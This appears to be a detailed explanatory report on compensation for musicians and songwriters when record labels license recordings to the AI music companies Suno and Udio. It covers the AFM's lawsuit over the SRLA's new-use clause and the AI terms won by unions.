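MAC first demanded to know what percentage artists would receive when a model trains on their work or generates something new. It also asked whether Universal would pay artists their share of the Udio settlement or put it towards their unrecouped balances. Its director, Ron Gubitz, said that participation without fair compensation is "just permission". Universal had promised artists and songwriters "further revenue opportunities" in its announcement, and Kyncl has since promised that Warner's artists and songwriters will share Suno's subscription revenue, but neither company has published a percentage.

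Tiffany Red of the 100 Percenters wrote the Zendaya song "Replay" while signed to Universal. Discussing the song with Planet Money, she asked, "So if you went and settled this, where's my cut?"

Red could well get nothing from the settlement but something from the licence. Disney's Hollywood Records released "Replay", so her connection with Universal is presumably through publishing. The labels sued Udio only over recordings, and Universal reported the compensatory payment, which very probably came from Udio, in its recorded-music division, so a songwriter may have little claim to it. The new Udio licence does cover publishing. To use invented numbers, if the licence earned $100 for "Replay", and Red had written a third of the song and kept 75% of her publishing income, she would be due $25. Universal could put that towards any advance she still owed.

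Red compared the labels' settlements to a class action. In an American class action, a judge has to approve the settlement as fair, and class members can see and object to the proposed division of the money. Universal and Warner, by contrast, sued on their own behalf, so they could settle privately, and no judge reviewed what they would pass on to songwriters.

Music Creators North America, a coalition of songwriters' and composers' organisations in the US and Canada, wants the labels to publish the full details of their agreements and settlements. It said in late 2025 that it couldn't accept assurances about the Udio opt-in without seeing the whole deal in writing. The labels have told the court in the Suno case that their AI negotiations are commercially sensitive. The coalition also wants a uniform system of consent and fair pay, and a legal presumption that unlicensed training is unfair.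 The labels agree with the last demand, at least for AI companies.

Songwriters may not need every contract published in full. The royalty formula, the list of works and the permitted uses would give Red most of the information she wants, and would reveal less about the price than the whole agreement. In a joint statement from CIAM, an international council of music creators, the Asia-Pacific Music Creators Alliance makes a similar request for information about the scope of the licences and how royalties work.

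The Artists Rights Alliance shares the open letter's demands, and one of its board members, Tift Merritt, also signed *Say No to Suno*, a public appeal against the company, with Gubitz, Lindvall and colleagues. Gubitz says MAC is "not anti-AI", which is consistent with signing if the objection is to how Suno built its business. The signatures suggest that Suno's licence from Warner hasn't satisfied Merritt or Gubitz. Suno told Planet Money that it believes "the best music will always be made by people" and has safeguards to help users create new songs instead of copying existing ones. Much of the criticism is about training, which this response about output doesn't address.

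### What do the British groups want?

British musicians' groups raised the contract problem before there were any deals. When news broke in June 2025 that the majors were negotiating with Suno and Udio, Phil Kear of the Musicians' Union said it would be "very concerning" if the labels relied on historical contracts without consulting musicians. Tom Gray, who chairs the Ivors Academy, the UK's songwriters' association, feared that creators would have neither an opt-in nor an opt-out. Complete Music Update's *"History repeating itself" say music creators as majors start negotiations* (2025) reports that Kear compared the situation to streaming, where musicians were still seeking a fair share of income more than 15 years after the first Spotify deals. Gray said that labels which had joined a campaign called Make It Fair now seemed to be "on the make".

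The two organisations work with groups for featured artists, producers and managers in the Council of Music Makers. In *Action Required*, the council demands explicit consent before a recording or song goes into any AI licensing deal, and control over training and output. It wants musicians to share in lump sums, equity and legal settlements as well as royalties. Its *Five fundamentals for music and AI* adds that companies can't infer consent to training, which would rule out relying on the general wording of an old contract.

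These demands go further for session musicians than most American proposals, because the council's term "music-makers" includes hired players and studio producers. They also cover equity and settlements, so a label could not keep money just because it isn't tied to a particular track.

The council says it sent the major labels questions about AI licensing in July 2023. More than two years later, they still hadn't answered, according to Complete Music Update's *Misleading rhetoric and deceitful buzzwords not good enough*. Complete Music Update has since said the majors sometimes argue that such questions should wait while the business models develop. The British groups think musicians lost out in streaming by waiting, because the labels and services had already agreed on how to divide the money by the time anyone could see how it worked.

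### Who supports the deals?

Some campaigners for musicians welcomed the settlements. Ed Newton-Rex runs Fairly Trained, a non-profit that certifies AI companies that license their training data. He called Universal's deal with Udio "a huge win" because Udio would pay for training data and keep its output on its own platform. He also expected Universal to ask artists and songwriters for permission, so his support depended partly on a promise whose scope is still unclear.

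Thurlow's *Why This Messy Suno/ WMG Deal Is Still a Big Win* makes the best case for Warner's more open arrangement with Suno. Fans were already using AI to rework famous songs, and artists earned nothing from it. The deal moves Suno to licensed models and gives artists a way to take part and get paid. Thurlow, who discloses that he knows many people at Suno, also asks whether Warner will pressure its artists and whether those with unrecouped balances will really have a choice. An artist who owes the label money and needs its funding for another album may find it hard to refuse, even if the label only asks.

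Few artists besides Ali Gatie are known to have taken part so far. Gatie thinks fan remixes could benefit artists if someone finds a way to make money from them. Thurlow expected many more artists to hold out than did when streaming began. None of the companies has published how many artists have opted in or declined, and Suno hasn't launched its remix products, which Warner's artists would have to opt in to.

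## Do union contracts oblige the labels to pay session musicians?

Session musicians usually can't stop a label from licensing a recording they played on, so their claim to a share of the AI money depends mainly on their union's contract. The Sound Recording Labor Agreement (SRLA), which the AFM negotiates with record companies, requires a label to pay musicians when it puts their recording to a "new use". But the SRLA takes the rate for a new use from whichever other AFM agreement covers that use, and none covers AI training. Universal and Warner say they therefore owe nothing. The AFM says they still have to pay, and a federal judge in Manhattan has yet to decide whether the union's lawsuit can go ahead.

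### The lawsuit so far

The American Federation of Musicians (AFM) sued in the Southern District of New York on 5 June 2026 (case number 1:26-cv-04760), under a federal law that lets unions sue employers for breaking a collective agreement. Its *Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* names Universal Music Group, Inc. and Warner Music Group Corp. as defendants. The union wants the court to declare that the labels broke the Sound Recording Labor Agreement (SRLA) by not paying musicians and by not telling the union which recordings they had licensed. It also seeks unspecified damages, legal costs and interest, according to Law360's *Musicians Say UMG, Warner Stiffed Them On AI Licensing* (2026). It hasn't asked the court to cancel the licences.

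Warner's first defence was that the AFM had sued the wrong company. In a letter to the court on 10 July, Warner Music Group (2026) said that Warner Music Group Corp. is a holding company that never signed the SRLA, owns no copyrights and has no licence with Suno or Udio. On 24 July, the AFM sued two Warner labels instead, Warner Records and Atlantic Recording Corp. The AFM says that both labels and Universal have signed the SRLA.

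Judge Edgardo Ramos met both sides on 21 July and allowed the labels to ask for dismissal, as Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians' union files amended lawsuit against Universal and Warner* (2026) reports. Universal filed its motion on 5 August and the Warner labels on 14 August. The AFM opposed both on 4 September, and the labels had until 11 September to reply. Ramos was still considering the motions when Houghton reported on the case four days later, and he appears not to have ruled by early December.

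Sony isn't a defendant because it has no licence with either service. The contract applies when a record company uses a recording, so it doesn't cover Suno's unlicensed copying of Sony's recordings. Complete Music Update's *AFM insists 'new use' clause in its musicians agreement applies to AI* (2026) suggests that Sony has avoided the lawsuit only because it hasn't yet agreed a deal with Udio. But the union's argument could already apply to some of Sony's other licences, such as its licence with Klay, another AI music company, which all three majors licensed in November 2025.

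### How Article 21(a) works

The full text of the new-use clause, Article 21(a), is in the American Federation of Musicians' *Sound Recording Labor Agreement* (2017), an earlier edition of the contract. The union quotes the payment clause in the same words in its amended complaint. The current edition ran from 13 March 2023 to 31 January 2026, according to the American Federation of Musicians' *Sound Recording Labor Agreement Letter of Acceptance* (2023). It was therefore in force when Universal and Warner signed their licences with Udio and Suno in October and November 2025.

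Article 21(a) applies to any "phonograph record" that a company has made under an SRLA since January 1954. The American Federation of Musicians' *SRLA Signatory Packet* (2026) acknowledges that this term is out of date, but the contract defines it to include digital files and formats not yet invented. The agreement covers instrumentalists, arrangers, orchestrators, copyists and synthesizer programmers. If Atlantic recorded Aretha Franklin's "Respect" under the union contract in 1967, the drummer Roger Hawkins would qualify. The backing singers would not, because a different union represents singers.

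The label must pay the musicians when it uses the recording "for a purpose not covered by this Agreement". Licensing a recording to another company can count as using it, since later paragraphs of the same article set new-use payments for licences to film producers and video game makers. Neither side claims that the SRLA covers AI training. The AFM states in its complaint that it doesn't, and Warner quotes that statement in its defence.

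The label must then pay the musicians as if it had originally made the recording for the new purpose. It owes them "an amount equal to all payments" that the American Federation of Musicians (AFM) agreement for that purpose would require, including pension contributions but excluding health contributions. The AFM's *Sound Recordings* gives films, television and commercials as typical new uses.

Before the new use begins, the label must also notify the union on a form called Exhibit F. The form asks for:

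- the title, artist and release date of each recording
- the intended use, with tick boxes for records, films, multimedia projects and commercials, and a space for anything else
- the date of the licence, and the licensee's name and contact details

The form has no space for the price. A label can send a copy of the licence instead, with confidential parts blacked out.

Article 21 doesn't let musicians block AI licensing. Under Article 26, the label owns the recordings as "works made for hire" and can exploit them in any medium, "whether now known or hereafter invented". Hawkins's heirs could therefore use the contract to claim payment, but not to keep "Respect" out of an AI model.

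### Pricing a film licence and an AI licence

Suppose Universal licenses a 1965 recording with four session musicians to a film producer for $50,000. If the AFM's agreement for film work required $400 per musician for the shortest session plus a 12% pension contribution (both rates are invented), each musician would be due $448. The total would be $1,792, excluding any later payments the agreement might require.

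The total would be the same even if Universal had charged the producer $500,000, because the formula is based on session pay, not the licence fee. The 2017 contract has a different rule for cheap film licences. On a fee of $7,500 or less, musicians as a group are due 7% of the label's revenue or $165, whichever is greater, plus a pension payment. That money goes into funds the labels and the union have set up, not directly to the four players.

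Suppose Universal licenses the same recording to Udio for training. A 1965 recording qualifies if Universal made it under the union contract, and both sides accept that the SRLA doesn't cover training. The next step is to apply the AFM agreement that would cover the four musicians if they had recorded the track as training data, but no such agreement exists. The labels conclude that the payment is therefore zero, while the AFM argues that the musicians are still owed something.

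If a court agreed with the AFM, it would have to choose an amount, and the possible amounts vary widely. Suppose a label licensed 10,000 such recordings to Udio for $10 million. At the invented film rate, the label would owe $17.92 million, more than it earned from the licence. At 3% of revenue, the rate the 2017 contract requires for several newer uses, it would owe $300,000.

### What does the union actually know?

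Much of the AFM's complaint is "on information and belief", including most of its claims about the contents of the licences, which the union hasn't seen. Lawyers use this phrase when their client has reason to think something is true but has no first-hand knowledge of it.

| Claim | How the AFM states it | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Universal and Warner licensed recordings for AI training | Information and belief | The companies announced the licences, and Udio told its users that they cover training |
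| The labels were paid for past copying | Information and belief | Universal reported a payment that very probably came from Udio; Warner settled for undisclosed sums |
| The labels will earn more as the services use the music | Information and belief | Suno and Warner confirm a revenue share; Universal's terms with Udio are secret |
| Thousands of the licensed recordings fall under the SRLA | Information and belief | There is no public list |
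| The labels haven't paid session musicians for AI use | Fact | The labels say that they owe nothing |
| The labels haven't given the AFM the Exhibit F details | Fact | Warner says that it didn't have to |

Warner complained in its letter that the union made all of its important claims against the company "on information and belief", meaning without firsthand knowledge. This objection is fairly weak because the labels have the information that the union lacks. The federal appeals court for New York allowed this kind of claim in *Arista Records v. Doe* (2010), where record companies relied on it to sue people they couldn't yet identify for sharing music online.

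The claim about thousands of recordings is the most important one that outsiders can't check. It is very likely true if the labels licensed large parts of their American catalogues, because they have recorded under union contracts for more than 70 years. But some sessions were non-union or took place abroad, and recordings made before 1954 don't count.

At least one of the American Federation of Musicians' factual statements is out of date. The union alleges that Udio lets users market their songs on services like Spotify, a claim it took from the labels' copyright case, but Udio blocked downloads in October 2025. The error barely weakens the union's contract claim, which is about what the labels licensed.

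### If there is no rate, is there a debt?

Universal calls Article 21(a) "a rate-conversion provision, not an open-ended royalty provision". In its view, the clause determines which existing rate applies and has no effect if there is none. Its lawyers wrote that a payment measured by a non-existent agreement "is no payment at all", according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG asks court to dismiss US musicians' union lawsuit* (2026). Warner makes the same argument and quotes the AFM's website, where the union says that musicians receive the wages due under the agreement that covers the new medium.

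The AFM replies that the clause applies to every new use, whether or not the union has already negotiated a rate. It told the court that any other reading would be "nonsensical" given how quickly technology changes. The union says the clause was part of a 1999 bargain that let labels reuse recordings in ways nobody had thought of yet, as long as they paid the musicians. New-use clauses of some kind go back to the 1940s, so the 1999 version presumably revised an older rule.

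Judge Ramos pressed both sides on this at the July conference. He said the labels were presumably benefiting from their AI licences and asked why they shouldn't pay the music's authors. The AFM's lawyer, Eyad Asad, conceded that neither the SRLA nor any other union agreement sets a rate for AI. Ramos described Universal's position as that the musicians may be entitled to something, but the company has to negotiate the amount with the union. Universal's lawyer, Orin Snyder, said this was "precisely correct".

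Snyder conceded little, because American labour law already requires employers to negotiate with a union over pay in good faith, though it doesn't require them to agree to anything. The label is legally the author of a work made for hire, although Ramos calls the musicians "authors". The musicians' right to be paid therefore has to come from the contract.

The wording gives each side an argument. The AFM can point out that a label "shall pay" for a new use, and that the article's exceptions don't include uses that have no rate. The labels can point out that the formula refers to "the AFM agreement that would then be effective" and provides no alternative if no such agreement exists.

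Both readings have awkward consequences. Under the labels' reading, musicians have the least protection when a technology is newest, which is when a clause about unforeseen uses should help them most. A label could license its whole catalogue before the union had a chance to negotiate a rate. Under the AFM's reading, the labels agreed to pay an unknown amount for every future technology and left a judge to decide how much.

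Courts sometimes fill in a missing price. New York's highest court refused to in 1981, in *Joseph Martin, Jr., Delicatessen v. Schumacher*, because a lease left the renewal rent "to be agreed upon". But in 1989, in *Cobble Hill Nursing Home v. Henry & Warren Corp.*, it said that judges should look for an outside standard before deciding that a price is too vague to enforce. Federal law governs union contracts, but judges generally interpret them using ordinary contract principles, so Ramos could draw on either decision. The AFM would have a much stronger case if it could name a suitable standard, which is why it has also turned to the rules on sampling.

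Warner has two further objections that mostly depend on the first. It argues that the AFM hasn't suffered an injury that would allow it to sue, because the musicians haven't lost anything they were owed. But if the contract does require payment, not receiving it is an obvious injury. Warner also accuses the union of trying to place "a judicial thumb on the negotiation scales" while the two sides negotiate a new SRLA. The AFM answers that it wants Ramos to enforce the existing contract, not write a new one. It also says it had to go to court because the SRLA, unlike most union contracts, doesn't send disputes to an arbitrator.

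The union has a weaker claim to the money for past copying. Suno and Udio first trained their models without the labels' permission, so it is hard to describe that training as a use by the labels. Warner says that no AFM agreement entitles musicians to part of a legal settlement. The AFM alleges that the licences were partly retroactive, meaning that the labels approved the old training after the fact. That would help the union's case, but the union would need to see the contracts to prove it.

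### Do the sampling rules supply a price?

The SRLA has payment rules for sampling, which means building part of an existing recording into a new one. Under those rules, musicians are paid when someone encodes part of a recording into a computer for playback in another song, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians' union files opposition to Universal and Warner motions to dismiss* (2026). The AFM argues that the rules cover at least some of what Suno and Udio do.

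Training also begins with a copy of the recording on a computer, but the model doesn't normally play any of it back. In a 1999 article in the *NYU Law Review*, Abramson argued that sampling might be the greatest threat to instrumental musicians, because a sample is an actual recording of someone playing. Suno's model generates most of its drum parts rather than copying them from a recording, although it was trained on recordings of real drummers.

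The sampling rules would fit the Remix mode of Udio's planned app, Starstruck, much better, because that mode starts from an existing recording. The SRLA lets a label reissue a remixed recording without paying the musicians again, but only if the content is otherwise identical, which a reggae version of "Respect" wouldn't be. The AFM cites Starstruck's modes as evidence that the licences cover more than training. The app doesn't appear to have launched, so it is unclear whether anyone is owed money for it yet.

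Starstruck might also fall under a clause that neither side is reported to have raised. Under the 2017 contract, musicians as a group are due 3% of a label's revenue from licensing a recording for use in a mobile app other than a music player. That clause expired for new licences in January 2020. Warner still lists mobile applications among the uses the SRLA covers, which may mean the parties renewed the clause. If so, it could already set a rate for remixes on Starstruck, though probably not for training the model behind the app.

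The AFM also looks for a rate in its agreements on streaming and on music in videos, since people may use AI-generated songs in both ways. But these agreements require payment when musicians' recordings are used, and an AI-generated song usually isn't one of theirs. Nobody can reliably identify whose playing influenced it, either. Like the argument about sampling, this one is strongest when the user starts with a particular recording.

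At the July conference, Ramos drew a different lesson from sampling. He said that it had also started as a new use, and that unions, artists and labels had eventually negotiated a settlement. "Why is this any different?" he asked. The AFM can reply that the contract now includes the results of that negotiation, but his question suggests some sympathy for the labels' view that an AI rate should be set through bargaining.

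### What happened with video games?

Precedent also partly supports the labels. Warner's lawyer, who has represented the record companies in these negotiations since 2009, told Ramos that the SRLA's special terms for video games and foreign licences were the result of bargaining. In both cases, the two sides had disagreed about whether any AFM agreement applied. The labels want to handle AI the same way.

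The AFM cites this earlier disagreement as evidence that Article 21(a) is ambiguous. The union argues that the two sides would not have disagreed if the meaning were as plain as the labels say. The point is reasonable, but it only gets the union past the first stage of the case and doesn't show that the AFM's reading is right.

Letters in the 2017 contract show how the earlier disputes ended. In October 2011, the AFM gave up any claim for new-use payments on recordings that labels had already licensed for video games, consumer products and new media. It signed a similar waiver in April 2017 for several other uses, including mobile apps and low-fee film licences. In each case, musicians gained a rate for future licences.

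The letters are weak evidence of what Article 21(a) means. The union could argue that the labels wouldn't have needed a waiver if they had owed nothing, but companies often ask for waivers of claims they consider worthless, to be safe. The letters are more useful as a warning to session musicians. If the AFM settles the AI dispute in the same way, its members may be paid for future AI licences but receive nothing for the ones that Universal and Warner signed in 2025.

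Another letter in the contract may help the union more, because it suggests that the two sides knew how to leave payment to later bargaining. In 2006, they agreed that musicians' pay from new music-video technologies would be "subject to negotiations". Article 21(a) contains no such wording.

### Must the labels at least say what they licensed?

The union has a better argument about notice. Warner says that a label has to file Exhibit F only for a new use that musicians must be paid for under another AFM agreement, so without an agreement for AI it would have nothing to report. The AFM says that the duty to give notice is separate from any duty to pay, and that a label could otherwise escape liability by never telling the union what it had done.

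The text mostly supports the AFM. A label must notify the union before "such a 'new use'", and the preceding sentence describes a new use only as one for a purpose that the SRLA doesn't cover. Warner's reading adds the condition that another agreement sets a rate for the use. Warner can argue that the payment and notice requirements belong together because they are in the same article, but Exhibit F has a box for "other" uses, which would be odd if only uses with an established rate counted.

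Warner also says that the AFM's reading would be absurd because labels would have to report every licence, covered or not. But the 2017 contract comes close to requiring that. Under Article 24(b), a label that licenses an SRLA recording must tell the union within 60 days which recording it licensed, to whom and for what use. The article does not make this duty depend on a rate. It exempts some licences to put a recording on another record, and it lets a label correct an accidental failure to report once the union points it out.

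In its amended complaint, the AFM relies on Article 21 and Exhibit F and doesn't mention Article 24. That may be a missed opportunity, assuming the current contract has the same clause. Ramos can still read Article 24 when he interprets the rest of the contract, and the union could ask to amend its complaint again.

Winning on notice alone wouldn't get session musicians paid, at least not immediately. It is hard to say how much a musician loses by not receiving a list of licensed recordings. But the AFM would learn from the list how many of its members' recordings the labels had licensed, which it needs to know to judge any offer they make. The list would also be fairly easy for the labels to provide, since they presumably know which recordings they licensed and could leave out the price.

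### Do the 2024 complaints contradict the labels' defence?

The AFM calls the labels' position "especially untenable" because they warned the courts in 2024 that AI-generated music would dilute artists' royalties. This is effective public criticism, but it adds little to the contract claim. The labels weren't discussing Article 21, and a company can believe that AI threatens musicians without having agreed to pay them for it.

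The labels' complaints argued in detail that training uses the recordings. This would help the AFM more if the labels now denied it, but they haven't done so against the union. The labels' public praise for the settlements is also of limited use to the union. Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, called the Suno deal "a victory for the creative community that benefits everyone", but such a general statement is unlikely to create a contractual right to payment.

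### What happens if the case survives?

On a motion to dismiss, Ramos has to assume that the facts in the AFM's complaint are true and ask whether they could amount to a breach of the SRLA. He can decide what the contract means if it has only one reasonable reading. If it has two, the case normally continues so that both sides can produce evidence of what the negotiators intended. The AFM therefore only has to persuade him that its reading is reasonable, not that it is better than the labels'.

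Ramos could also split the case by dismissing the payment claim, on the ground that no rate exists, and letting the notice claim continue. Going by the contract's wording, that would be sensible. But he may well let the payment claim continue, because the standard at this stage is low. If he dismisses everything, the AFM can appeal, but meanwhile it would have to bargain for an AI rate.

If any part of the case survives, the next step is discovery, which Ramos has put on hold until he rules. The AFM would probably ask for:

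- the licences with Suno and Udio, including the price and any retroactive permission
- the lists of recordings that the labels supplied, and the session reports that identify who played on them
- notes and drafts from the negotiations over Article 21
- records of what the labels paid in the past when a new use had no established rate

The union would also want to know whether Suno or Udio signed an "assumption agreement". Under the 2017 contract, a label can use one to pass its duties to the company that licenses a recording. If Suno had signed one, Warner could argue that musicians should ask Suno for the money. Neither company has said that one exists.

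Warner opposes discovery partly because it would involve "sensitive AI licensing negotiations and terms". Universal and Sony failed to obtain Warner's contract with Suno in their copyright case, where the magistrate judge considered it only marginally relevant. The AFM would have a stronger claim to see it, because its case is about whether that licence triggered a duty to pay. Even then, Ramos would probably limit access to the union's lawyers and experts, so the musicians might learn which of their recordings the labels had licensed but not the price.

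The case may well end before anyone sees those documents. Ramos has encouraged the two sides to keep negotiating, and Universal says it expects to resolve the dispute that way. A new SRLA could include an AI rate and another waiver of past claims, which would leave the meaning of Article 21(a) undecided.

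## What AI terms have musicians' unions won by bargaining?

Singers have won more than instrumentalists so far. Since April 2024, the record labels' contract with SAG-AFTRA, the American union for singers and actors, has required a label to get a singer's consent before releasing a recording that uses a digital copy of the singer's voice. The American Federation of Musicians (AFM), which represents instrumentalists, has won some AI protection in film and television but none in the Sound Recording Labor Agreement (SRLA), its contract with the labels. Neither union appears to have won payment from a record label for training AI on its members' recordings, which the AFM is now demanding.

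### The talks over the next SRLA

The AFM is bargaining with Universal, Sony, Warner and Disney's Hollywood Records. The first round took place in Los Angeles on 13–15 January 2026 and the second began in New York on 10 March, according to the AFM (2026). The union's priorities are AI protections and better pay and benefits, so it could end up trading one for the other.

The two sides extended the old contract from 31 January to 31 July. American labour law generally requires employers to keep the old pay rates after a contract expires while they bargain over a new one. On 20 October the AFM launched a public campaign and petition, and *Human Made Human Paid* (AFM, 2026) gave 3 November as the date talks would resume. Neither side appears to have announced an agreement by early December, and there is no sign of a ratification vote.

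The union's slogan is "consent, credit and compensation". *Musicians Take On A.I* (Elsila, 2026) explains to members of the AFM's New York local that this means musicians could opt in or out of training, labels would credit them by name, and they would be paid. *AFM launches 'Human Made, Human Paid' AI Music Campaign* (Houghton, 2026) describes a broader demand, under which musicians could also refuse synthetic copies of their playing and would share in both licence fees and later royalties.

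"In or out" doesn't specify what happens when a musician doesn't respond. For example, Roger Hawkins, the drummer on "Respect", died in 2021. Warner would have to find his heirs and get their consent under an opt-in, but they might never hear about the licence under an opt-out.

The Trichordist's *Human Made, Human Paid* (2026) argues that performers' publicity rights already give them a say over AI training. But few listeners could identify a session drummer by style, so most AFM members would need their union contract to give them a right to refuse.

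The negotiators are also concerned with payment and record-keeping systems, which have had less publicity. Caleb Vaughn, who represents rank-and-file musicians in the talks, puts improving these systems first in AFM Local 47's *SLRA Negotiations Report*. A label can't pay the players on an old recording without knowing who they were. Union session reports should help, since the standard form has spaces for the songs, the musicians' names and their instruments.

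The labels' offers on AI aren't public. The closest the labels have come to a public position was in July, when Universal said in court that it should negotiate any amount with the union.

### How video games and foreign licences got a rate

According to Warner's lawyer, the SRLA's negotiated terms for video games and foreign licences date from 2009. The AFM's *Sound Recording Labor Agreement Signatory Packet* (2026), a guide for record companies, gives the current rates:

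| Use of a recording | What the label owes |
|---|---|
| Video game, flat fee under $30,000 | 3% of the fee |
| Video game, flat fee of $30,000 or more | $198 to each musician who gets no royalty, plus pension and any other applicable payments |
| Video game, variable fee, under $30,000 in the first five quarters | 3.25% of the fee collected |
| Video game, variable fee, $30,000 or more in that time | The same $198 per musician, plus the extras |
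| Film, television or advertising, foreign licensee | 4% of the fee, from $150 to $4,500 |
| Consumer products and some online video, foreign licensee | 3% of the fee, up to $3,500 |

These terms gave musicians a definite payment, but not a large one. The $198 is about 40% of the $488.29 that a basic three-hour recording session now pays. It also doesn't rise with the price of the licence, so four session musicians would share $792, plus the extras, whether the game company paid $30,000 or $300,000. The foreign terms also limit what musicians receive, through a cap. If a foreign film producer paid $500,000, 4% would be $20,000, but the cap would reduce it to $4,500. A similar cap on AI payments would leave musicians with the same amount however fast Suno grew.

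A more recent term covers deals that are closer to an AI licence. Since 2023, a label that licenses its catalogue to a service such as TikTok for a single price has owed the same percentages as for on-demand streaming. Nobody has to work out a separate fee for each song, which would also help with Suno or Udio.

It took the AFM years to get better terms for streaming. Its *New Recording Agreement* (2017), published about six years after Spotify launched in the US, says the union's negotiators "fought hard" to tie musicians' residual and pension funding to streaming.

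The guide also confirms that the 3% rate for mobile apps is still in force, which strengthens the case for applying it to remixes on Udio's Starstruck. But the rate doesn't cover apps whose main purpose is playing records, and the labels could argue that people will mainly use Starstruck to play music.

Sampling is more expensive. A label generally owes $400 for the first recording sampled in a new song and $250 for each additional one, with different terms if the song earns more than $25,000. If a court treated training as sampling and charged $400 for each of 10,000 recordings, the label would owe $4 million, compared with $300,000 at 3% of a $10 million licence. The AFM therefore has a good reason to argue in court that the sampling rules should apply.

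### What singers won in 2024

SAG-AFTRA's members approved their Sound Recordings Code on 30 April 2024 with 97.69% of the vote, according to the union's *Members Ratify Sound Recordings Contract* (2024). At the time, the industry was worried mainly about cloned voices, and the labels did not sue Suno and Udio until two months later.

The rules on voice cloning are fairly strict. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. for Sound Recordings* (2025) explains that before a label releases a track containing a voice replica, it must get consent in a separate document, with reasonably specific details of the intended use. It generally has to ask again for each project, although special rules apply to high-earning artists when assets are sold. If the singer has died without consenting, the label must ask their representative or estate. A singer who disputes the consent can have the track taken down and claim damages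 if the label is slow to remove it.

Featured artists are paid for a replica under their royalty contracts. Session singers get at least the union rate for three "sides", a pay unit roughly equal to a song, for each project. If a label holds a session to record material for a replica, it must give 48 hours' notice and pay for the session as work.

SAG-AFTRA's *Artificial Intelligence Agreement* defines a replica narrowly, however. It must be made "exclusively from recordings featuring the voice of that individual Artist" and be readily identifiable as that artist. An anonymous gospel choir generated by a model trained on thousands of singers doesn't fit this definition. Backing singers would have trouble using the rule against Suno, even if its model learned partly from them.

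Another clause covers purely synthetic vocals that don't imitate anyone in particular. A label that creates such a track must pay streaming royalties into the Sound Recordings Distribution Fund as though a person had sung it. If the label licenses the track for use in another medium, it only has to notify the union and negotiate payment in good faith. The royalty requirement removes some of the incentive to replace session singers, but it applies only to the labels' own releases, so Suno users don't have to pay anything under it.

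SAG-AFTRA's summary of the code lists no right to refuse AI training and no payment for it. If the union asks, labels must meet with it twice a year to discuss what they are doing with generative AI. The code expires on 31 December 2026, so the union will soon have its own chance to bargain over training.

### Film and television

AI was also an issue in the AFM's film and television talks in early 2024. After ten days of bargaining with the studios, union president Tino Gagliardi said the two sides still hadn't resolved it (AFM, 2024). They later reached a deal that Gagliardi said established "critical guardrails against the misuse" of AI (NYC Central Labor Council, *AFM Secures Tentative Agreement with AMPTP, Delivering Historic Wins for Musicians*).

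That phrase is too vague to establish whether a studio may train a model on a film score. The contract evidently sets no price for training. The AFM could have used such a price in its case against the labels, but its lawyer told the court that no union agreement has a rate for AI.

SAG-AFTRA's 2023 film and television contract for actors has a similar gap. The union told members it could revisit AI training if the courts and the Copyright Office found that consent was necessary. It also warned that a producer can refuse to hire someone who won't agree to a digital replica. The AFM may face the same problem with new recordings, because a label that needs a guitarist's consent for training could hire a different guitarist who gives it.

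| Agreement | Digital replicas | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Singers' Sound Recordings Code | Consent and payment | No term in the union's summary |
| SAG-AFTRA film and television, 2023 | Consent, but a producer may refuse to hire those who decline | Left for later |
| AFM film and television, 2024 | "Guardrails", details unclear | No rate; other terms unclear |
| SRLA | No specific AI term | No specific AI term; the AFM claims payment and notice under the new-use clause |

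### Could AI money go through the existing funds?

Labels generally pay the SRLA's percentage fees into some combination of the musicians' pension fund, the Sound Recording Special Payments Fund and the Music Performance Trust Fund. The Special Payments Fund sends session musicians an annual payment based largely on their union recording wages over the previous five years. The Music Performance Trust Fund pays for free public concerts.

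Distributing AI money through these funds would be easy to administer, but the payments wouldn't depend on which recordings the AI companies used. Hawkins's heirs would probably get little or nothing from a licence for "Respect". A guitarist who had recently worked many union sessions would get more, even if no AI company had trained on their playing.

For digital radio, by contrast, SoundExchange collects the royalties and pays half to the owner of the recording and 45% to the featured artist. The remaining 5%, for session musicians and backing singers, goes to a fund that the AFM and SAG-AFTRA set up together. The fund identifies the players and singers on each recording and pays them individually, whether or not they are union members.

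AI money could reach musicians the same way, but the 5% rule doesn't automatically apply to it. The rule comes from the law on digital radio, while Suno and Udio negotiate their licences directly with the labels. Congress could extend the rule, or the labels could agree to a similar one with the unions. The fund would then need a different way to divide the money, because radio royalties depend on plays and training doesn't involve any. The simplest option would be to pay the same amount for each recording.

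The individual payments might be small. If a label licensed 10,000 recordings for $10 million, 5% would be $500,000, or $50 a recording. Instrumentalists would share half of that, so four players on one track would receive $6.25 each. A catalogue licence could easily cover far more recordings at a lower price each. Still, the payments could recur every year and grow with the AI company's revenue, and nobody would need to prove whose playing influenced which song.

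### Why the AFM sued during the talks

Universal complained to Music Business Worldwide that the AFM "chose this route during our collective bargaining negotiations", and said it would keep trying to resolve the issue in those talks. The labels have a reasonable case for bargaining, because a new contract could set a percentage, decide who receives it, and add rules on credit and synthetic copies. A judge is unlikely to do any of this. The contract would also cover Sony and Hollywood Records, which aren't defendants in the lawsuit.

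But Universal and Warner had already signed their licences with Udio and Suno when the SRLA talks opened, so a new rate might not apply to those licences. Without the lawsuit, the AFM might have to give up something else, such as better healthcare, to get money it believes the labels already owe.

The AFM can also use the lawsuit in bargaining, because the labels would probably pay more for a waiver of past claims if they thought they might lose in court. Warner objects to this kind of pressure, but a union can keep enforcing its current contract while it negotiates the next one. The tactic could backfire, since the labels would have less reason to pay for old licences if Judge Ramos dismissed the case.

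The AFM has less power over old recordings than its campaign suggests. The labels already own those recordings, so musicians can't withhold them by refusing to play and can only refuse to make new ones. This weakens Elsila's argument that musicians have leverage because AI companies need millions of recordings and a model can't learn from music that isn't in its training data.

A recording strike worked in the 1940s. The AFM banned its members from making records in August 1942, and the labels tried to get by with singers backed by vocal groups instead of bands. In November 1944, the last major labels agreed to pay royalties into a union fund, a forerunner of the Music Performance Trust Fund. A strike today would still disrupt new albums, but the labels could keep licensing their old ones to Suno and Udio, and could fill some of the gaps with non-union players or AI-generated parts.

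## What are independent musicians doing about Suno and Udio?

Many independent artists own their recordings, so an AI company that wants a licence has to get it from the artist instead of a label. But no label's settlement pays these artists, because Warner could settle only its own claims against Suno, and Universal only its own claims against Udio. If the services also copied songs that belonged to someone else, the labels had no right to collect money for them. The remaining major-label case against Suno won't pay them either, because the *First Amended Complaint* names only Universal and Sony companies as plaintiffs.

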